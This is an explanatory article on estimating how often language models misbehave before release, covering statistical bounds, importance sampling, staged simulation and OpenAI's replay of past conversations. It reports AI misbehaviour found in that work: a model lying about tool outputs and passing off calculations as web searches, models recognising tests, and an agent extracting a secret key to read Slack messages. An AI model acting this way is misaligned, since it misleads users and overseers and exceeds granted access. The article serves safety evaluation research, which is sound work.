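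Forecasting has improved, at least for average performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 tests, in which the correlation between prediction error and test scores was about −0.95, close to a perfect inverse relationship. A developer who can forecast a model's prediction error can therefore make a reasonable guess at its overall ability. But a correlation measured on well-known tests is less useful for predicting an ability that nobody has thought to test.

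*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that people often care about the harsh score itself. An invoice with one wrong digit, for example, is still wrong. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after the jump, when they know which ability to study. Finding it then shows that the jump could have been predicted, but not that researchers would have predicted it beforehand.

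### From running a model to releasing it

The emergence dispute is about whether developers can predict a large model's abilities from smaller models. Neither answer implies that they must release the large model to learn what it can do. Researchers found the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores by testing each version of the model on a set of problems. If the jump was real, developers had to train and test the large model to discover it, but they could do both before release.

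The same is true of the other examples in this section. A mathematician who wants the millionth digit of Rule 30 can compute it privately. Even if every quality of a language model were weakly emergent, the developer could run the simulation that revealed it in a laboratory. The network computes the same function there as it does in public, so the same complete input will give the same result. An argument that the model must be deployed, and not just run, needs the further premise that something essential to the run is available only in deployment.

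*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes deploying a model and seeing how people use it as "one of the best strategies" for finding new capabilities. On this view, the public is a source of good test questions, because people try tasks that a developer's staff would not have thought of and keep using the model for those that work.

Ganguli and colleagues were concerned about the same gap, and warned that a whole area of competence may remain unknown until someone happens to provide an input that calls on it. To illustrate this, they asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of real cases from Florida. They believed that nobody should use a language model for this purpose, and noted that people typically did not. Their experiment shows that researchers can investigate a harmful use before the public attempts it, if they think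 of that use in time.

Under Bedau's definition, a simulation needs the external conditions as well as the rule. For a system that is open to the outside world, these conditions include everything that enters while it runs. The developer of a language model has the rule, which consists of the weights and the software. The external conditions in deployment are the messages users will send, the documents they will attach and the web pages an agent will read. The developer doesn't have these in advance, but may be able to approximate them, for example by running the model on realistic traffic before release.

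## How rare a behaviour can testing before release detect?

Suppose a developer runs an unreleased model on 10,000 realistic prompts and finds no threats in the responses. The model may still make threats, but too rarely for this test to detect them. A simple statistical rule gives an upper limit on how common the threats could be.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model makes a threat in any one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The developer looks for the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

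(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n tests produces a threat, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of threats is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.03 per cent, or about one response in 3,300. The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would produce at least one threat in more than 95 per cent of 10,000-test runs. At 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

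If one response in 3,300 contained a threat, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 threats. The table shows how behaviours of different rarity would appear in testing and in use.

| True rate | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Expected cases in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
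| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million | 10 |

A one-in-a-million behaviour will therefore almost certainly not appear in 10,000 tests, but it will almost certainly occur in ten million uses. The largest services handle billions of requests a day.

The rule also assumes that the person or program judging the responses detects every threat. If half go undetected, the bound doubles to 6/n. The tests must also be independent. Sending one prompt 10,000 times sets a bound for that prompt only, and under greedy decoding on a batch-invariant server it amounts to a single test.

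The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests and real use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of prompt is equally common in both. Suppose a model makes a threat whenever a conversation reaches its hundredth message. If one conversation in 1,000 gets that far in real use, but only one in 100,000 does in the tests, then 10,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no threats. The developer would report an upper bound of one in 3,300, while the real rate was one in 1,000. More tests of the same kind would lower the upper bound for the test conversations but would not make them more like real ones.

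### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A tester who records only whether each response was harmful loses information about how likely each prompt was to produce harm. One prompt may produce a harmful response once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion, but a single attempt at either will usually give a harmless response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured this difference and used it to forecast failures that had not yet appeared.

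A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that prompt once. The overall rate of the behaviour is the average elicitation probability over all prompts.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. Testers can sample many responses and count the harmful ones. If they care about one exact sentence, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which takes a single forward pass.
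2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 become scores of −1.93, −1.53 and −0.83.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to ln n, where 1/n is the share of test prompts that score at least as high. In a set of 1,000 prompts, the highest score belongs at n = 1,000 and the tenth highest at n = 100.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability.

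For example, if the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 test prompts is 0.01 and the tenth highest is 0.001, the line can, for simplicity, be drawn through just these two points. Every tenfold increase in n then adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt is 4.6 per cent among 10,000 prompts and 13 per cent among 100,000, compared with 1 per cent in the test.

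The straight line is an assumption from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns, and the line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expected the line to fit because a model's loss also falls in a regular way as training continues, but this analogy does not prove that it will.

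To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to extract information about making or handling the substance. They then used small sets of these prompts to forecast the results for large sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

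The researchers also forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability in the larger set. They used four models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generation, with 100 to 1,000 test prompts and 10,000 to 90,000 prompts in the simulated deployment. Across these settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, while those from a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low in 72 per cent. The simpler method makes the worst prompts look safer than they are because ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail.

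The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the same forecasts were wrong by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been wrong by more than three on average, a factor of over 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

The method did better at predicting the share of prompts that would exceed a chosen elicitation probability, such as 50 per cent, when almost none of the test prompts had exceeded it. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the log-normal method's were off by a factor of at least 2,000.

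Jones and colleagues also calculated the chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one harmful response. This is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of the i-th prompt. It can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful response. With 10,000 prompts that each have a one-in-10,000 chance, it is 63 per cent.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, although a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. In some cases, no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50 per cent but a prompt in the larger set did. The method predicted this three times out of four.

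The researchers assumed in all their forecasts that test prompts and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. They did not study people who adjust their prompts after seeing the model's responses, and they did not extrapolate by more than three orders of magnitude. They suggest that the same line could extend to billions of prompts, but going from 1,000 to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and the effect of a small error in the slope grows with the distance extrapolated.

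### Importance sampling

Testers can also look for harmful responses directly, by optimising prompts or retraining the model until it misbehaves. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen, and Jones and colleagues note that it may find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. Importance sampling also deliberately makes the model misbehave, but then corrects the result to estimate how often the behaviour would occur without that intervention.

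Suppose a model can give two harmful responses to a certain prompt, A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002. The total risk is one in 10,000, so a tester who samples 500 responses has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing either. The tester therefore makes an altered copy of the model that gives each harmful response 10 per cent of the time. Among 500 responses from the copy, about 50 will be A and 50 will be B.

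The tester weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The weight is 0.00008/0.1 = 0.0008 for A and 0.0002 for B. Adding up the weights gives 50 × 0.0008 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives 0.0001, the correct risk. In general, for k responses x_1 to x_k sampled from the copy,

estimated risk = (1/k) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i)

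where p is the probability under the original model, q is the probability under the copy, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The tester doesn't need to know the total risk in advance, because once a response exists, the model can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding harmful responses is the difficult part, and the altered copy does that.

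The method can fail without warning if the copy produces some kind of harmful response much less often than the original model does. Suppose a further harmful response, C, has a probability of 0.0001 under the original model but only 0.000001 under the copy, which brings the true risk to 0.0002. In 500 samples the copy has a 99.95 per cent chance of never producing C, in which case the tester will report about half the true risk. If C does appear, its weight of 100 will raise the estimate to about 0.2. Over endless repetitions of the test the estimates would average out to the true risk, even though almost every individual estimate would be wrong.

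In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful responses. To show why it was needed, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training). The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful response from greedy decoding, and the share that received at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples.

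| Model | One greedy response | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A program judged the responses, and its mistakes matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" response to 63 per cent of requests, even from a model that never gave one. This judge probably made fewer mistakes than that, since it flagged no responses to 82 per cent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B.

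The researchers made the altered copies using a technique called steering. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers passing between its layers, on harmful and harmless examples, and calculated the average difference between the two sets. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful responses more common. To keep the copy close to the original, they blended the two models' token probabilities or let the original take over after the first few tokens. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need 10 to 20 times as many.

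The evidence is weakest for the rarest responses. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. A response with a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring appears on average only once in that many samples, and about 37 per cent of the time it does not appear at all.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make a harmful response more likely. Some rewordings still changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but 19 per cent for the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for another that asks for the same thing.

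Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining the copy's weights instead of steering it. With n ordinary samples, the relative error for an event of probability p is about 1/√(np), so measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10 per cent takes about 100 billion samples. After training, their method needed 128 samples per estimate. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95 per cent of estimates typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

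They achieved this on two small models, GPT-2 and a version of Google's Gemma 2, and mostly for simple events, such as a particular word appearing in the next 50 tokens. They chose such events because they could calculate the true probabilities in another way. With training included, the method was over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling for the rarest single-word events, but at most 11 times more efficient when three words had to appear in any order. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights a tester sees "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths", which is the problem with response C.

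### Sequential rare-event simulation

If a behaviour comes in degrees, a tester can also estimate the probability of an extreme case in stages, by multiplying the chance of a mild case, the chance that a mild case is also moderate, and the chance that a moderate case is also extreme. Each of these probabilities is large enough to measure with a reasonable number of samples.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this idea to measure how often models write far too much. In one experiment, they estimated the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning set to high, would generate at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short random prompt.

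They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new response also reached 878 tokens, until they again had 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of this second set reached 1,719 tokens. Repeating the process raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens. In the fourth set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000.

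The process took 3,700 responses, because each new set reused 100 prompts from the previous one. The same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response of that length, too few for a reliable estimate. In four cases where ordinary sampling was also feasible, the average results of the two methods agreed.

These figures do not estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use, because the prompts are artificial. Eshra and colleagues generate a random point in a 200-dimensional space and convert it into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The tokens need not form a sensible request. Phi-4-reasoning exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 of its prompts, and it would be useless if people's questions had the same effect. The researchers describe their results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models under identical conditions. Replacing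 the surrogate changed the prompts, which changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

The method also works only for behaviour that can be measured by degree. Length and repetition can be, but many important failures either happen or don't. If an agent deletes a customer's data in one run out of a million, a tester may find nothing in the other runs to rank as close to a deletion. Yang and colleagues handle this by training their copy on a related signal, such as the probability of issuing a delete command, while still counting only actual deletions as failures.

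Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied the staged approach to a model's activations instead of its prompts. In models with only one to four layers, they estimated the chance that one chosen token would be the most probable next token, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched through prompts often found none that produced the token and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Working with activations reduces that problem, but the sampler relies on an approximate description of the activations that real text produces, and errors in that description carry over into the estimate.

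Their comparison also shows that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The new method usually did better when both errors counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted more heavily. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high, but a developer whose staff must investigate every alarm might not.

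### What does each method need?

The methods differ in what the tester must define and how much access to the model they require. The last column gives the rarest events, or the longest extrapolation, in the experiments described above.

| Method | What the tester must define | Access needed | Prompts | Reach in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Anything a judge can recognise | Responses | A sample resembling real use | About 3/n after n clean tests |
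| Forecasting from the worst prompts | A keyword, sentence or judging rule | Responses or token probabilities | A sample resembling real use | Up to 1,000 times the number of test prompts |
| Importance sampling, steered copy | A judging rule, with examples | Weights | A fixed list | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Importance sampling, retrained copy | A yes-or-no event and a related training signal | Weights | One fixed prompt at a time | 1 in a billion, on small models |
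| Staged simulation with prompts | A severity score | Responses | Artificial | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Staged simulation with activations | One target token | Activations | A specified distribution | 1 in a billion, on very small models |

A company that builds a model has its weights and could use any of these methods. A customer who uses the model through a commercial service can't steer or retrain it, so is limited to methods that need only its responses.

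Importance sampling with a fixed prompt measures how often sampling produces a bad response to that prompt, but not how often users will send the prompt or something like it. To estimate the overall rate before release, a developer would have to repeat the measurement over a representative set of prompts. Angell and colleagues took a step towards this by using their estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests would be harder.

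### Behaviour that nobody has defined

All the specialised methods begin with a definition of the behaviour. In the general framework of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), the analyst first chooses an "observable", a quantity that can be calculated from each response. The paper's example is how hard the text is to read, measured in a small model trained on children's stories. With this observable, the method can find extremely unreadable stories, but it would not flag a readable story that contained a threat.

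Researchers can find specific failures without predicting them by searching for a broadly defined behaviour. Eshra and colleagues searched only for long or repetitive responses, without specifying a cause. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the length limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the available tokens, so the user would have received no text. Other models wrote that they were stuck or confused and then carried on generating. The researchers could find these failures because they all raised the score being measured, which bad advice of ordinary length would not have done.

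Only ordinary sampling allows a completely open search, in which a person or another model reads the responses and reports anything strange. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) showed in retrospect that an open search of replayed conversations would have found one behaviour that OpenAI had not been looking for. But the rule of three applies to open searches too. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million of them, and the person or model reading the responses must also recognise it as a failure.

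These methods are therefore all likely to miss a behaviour that is very rare and that nobody has defined in advance. Deployment produces far more responses than any test, so the behaviour will probably occur there, but someone still has to notice it.

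## Can deployment be simulated before release?

Sheahan (2026) wrote in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some "unknown unknowns" appear "only once models are exposed to the full distribution of real-world use". But in June 2026, Sheahan and other OpenAI researchers published a way to expose a model to a large sample of real use before release.

Williams and colleagues' method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with the new model in place of the old one. They used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates in real use. If such forecasts are accurate, a developer can use old conversations to learn much of what would otherwise emerge only after release.

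### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies, using an automated system, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and measure the share of the new replies that show it. This share is the forecast of its prevalence after release.
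5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a tax form. The simulation might keep the first four messages and GPT-5.2's replies to the first three, then have GPT-5.4 answer the fourth. It discards the fifth message because the user wrote it in response to GPT-5.2's fourth reply.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each set of forecasts needs conversations with the preceding model, so the four models allowed three sets. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of them kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. Most of the others were kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 graded all the replies, so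 the "actual" rates are also a model's judgements.

The sample left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

### Did the forecasts come true?

The researchers first checked whether the simulation could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent). With smaller changes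 included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Three of the 13 cases concerned extremist content, which no model had produced in response to the challenging prompts. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. But the three predictions of no change also reflect a weakness of hand-picked prompts. Extremist content became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, and only the simulation predicted a rise.

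Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
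| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best prediction was that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which it did. Its worst was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off a calculation as a web search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast.

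Over all three releases, the forecasts and the actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour's true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Across the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the forecasts had a correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts would have given about 0.87.

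### The registered test

Williams and colleagues had committed themselves in advance to a stricter test. The forecasts had to beat the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They scored each prediction with the formula

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted share of replies and q is the actual share. The loss is lowest when the two are equal. For calculator hacking, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 has a loss of about 0.0039, while GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 has a loss of about 0.0033, so the simple assumption did better.

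The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it failed the test. The p-value was 0.66, which means chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. Common behaviours affect the average loss most. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5, and without that category the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

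The simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Its forecasts were more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, before release, a developer can't tell from the forecasts which categories will change a lot, and a predicted jump may be an error in the simulation.

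The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, but before looking at the results, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. Once they had seen the results, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The table shows how many categories the simulation won at each stage, with the p-value.

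| Forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | 11 of 20 (0.64) | 7 of 9 (0.13) |
| After release, before seeing results | 12 of 20 (0.20) | 8 of 9 (0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (0.66) | 6 of 9 (0.047) |

The forecasts made strictly before release therefore did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. After corrections, the p-value for the comparison with the challenging prompts is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

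### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken, or because the simulation doesn't run the model exactly as ChatGPT does. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. The model and the openings matched real use, so any difference in the rates, apart from chance, came from the simulation.

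Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies through different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since corrected. This mismatch apparently hid most of the calculator hacking, even though the weights were right and the conversations were real.

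The actual rates were also unstable. In the median case, a behaviour's rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI sometimes changes a deployed model's standing instructions, and people use ChatGPT differently at different times of year, so the same weights can produce more misbehaviour in one month than in another.

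This drift limits how accurate any forecast can be. The researchers checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against two weeks of conversations from March 2026, and a forecast that was right for those weeks might have been wrong by the summer. They now think they should have taken their openings from the most recent conversations instead of from the whole previous deployment.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers intended. It was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT conversations from this period. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was higher than that of any other misaligned behaviour in the study.

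OpenAI could have found the behaviour before release. When the researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer openings from GPT-5's conversations, their automated search found it. The openings came from conversations with GPT-5, which had not shown the behaviour, so users did not have to do anything new to provoke it. This is a counterexample to the claim that unexpected behaviour can be discovered only in deployment.

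This is only one example, though, and the behaviour is fairly common. The researchers also ran the search already knowing that there was something to find, and they describe the result as limited evidence. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour that the simulation could have missed, so it did not provide a second test. That search covered about 700,000 conversations. The researchers calculated that it would very probably have found anything that occurred in more than one reply in 35,000, assuming that it never overlooks a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

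The poor forecast for GPT-5.4 shows how the search could fail. At the simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain only three or four cases of calculator hacking. If the behaviour had been new in GPT-5.4, the search might easily have missed it, even though it occurred 35 times per 100,000 real replies.

### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI reports that this evaluation awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because the prompts come from people who were not testing the model.

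Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. The table gives the percentage of transcripts in each group.

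| Transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

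Much of the difference comes from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that the model misclassified as tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations don't look like tests, but weaker evidence that a model can't tell a replay from real use. A detector that labelled a random 5 per cent of all transcripts as tests would produce the same match. For coding agents, the researchers ran a stricter check by showing a judge the real and simulated versions side by side.

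### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's task means restoring everything its tools read or change to its earlier state, which is often impractical when a single task involves hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator could consult the original run, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

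GPT-5.4 then judged which run in each pair was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, the original run helps the imitator less when the new model acts very differently from the old one, and those may be the runs developers most need to predict.

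OpenAI has since used simulated tools to assess several new models, and it reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a simulation that predicted GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of staff use showed increases of similar size. This prediction was easier to make, however, because some of the simulation's openings came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

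For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation covered 54,218 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 34 of Astra's runs contained a seriously unwanted action, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was more likely than Sol to search for credentials, but less likely to misbehave in most other ways.

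The Astra results also raise doubts about whether replay still hides from the model that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several older models, so some of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation. When a judge compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

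OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better behaviour by excluding every task where either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer seriously unwanted actions than Sol. This check can't detect awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Replay still conceals the test better than conventional methods do. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found evaluation awareness in 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's responses, depending on how much the model reasoned.

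### Forecasts for later ChatGPT models

OpenAI also continued to forecast misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. By July the company was more confident in the method. It forecast that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health would fall by a similar proportion. It judged the overall risk essentially unchanged and released the model.

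The software had apparently improved. When GPT-5.5 answered openings from its own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the software too much since making its forecasts for GPT-5.5 to check them fairly. It therefore had not completed the fifth step for that release, and promised to prioritise such checks in future.

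The GPT-5.6 simulation showed no calculator hacking, which is encouraging. But the earlier simulation missed most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, so only a check against real conversations could confirm that the behaviour had gone.

### Can outsiders do the same?

OpenAI ran these studies on its own models, with its own graders and private conversations. To test whether outsiders could do something similar, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

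The researchers had each new model answer 100,000 of these old openings. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1.

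Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that conversation openings from WildChat also led to calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. People had written those openings at least a year before the model existed, so an outside researcher with early access to GPT-5.1 could have discovered the behaviour without OpenAI's private records.

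Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. They suggest that both methods may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as overconfidence, rather than the rare dangerous behaviour Petri is designed to find. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour other OpenAI models.

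### What old conversations leave out

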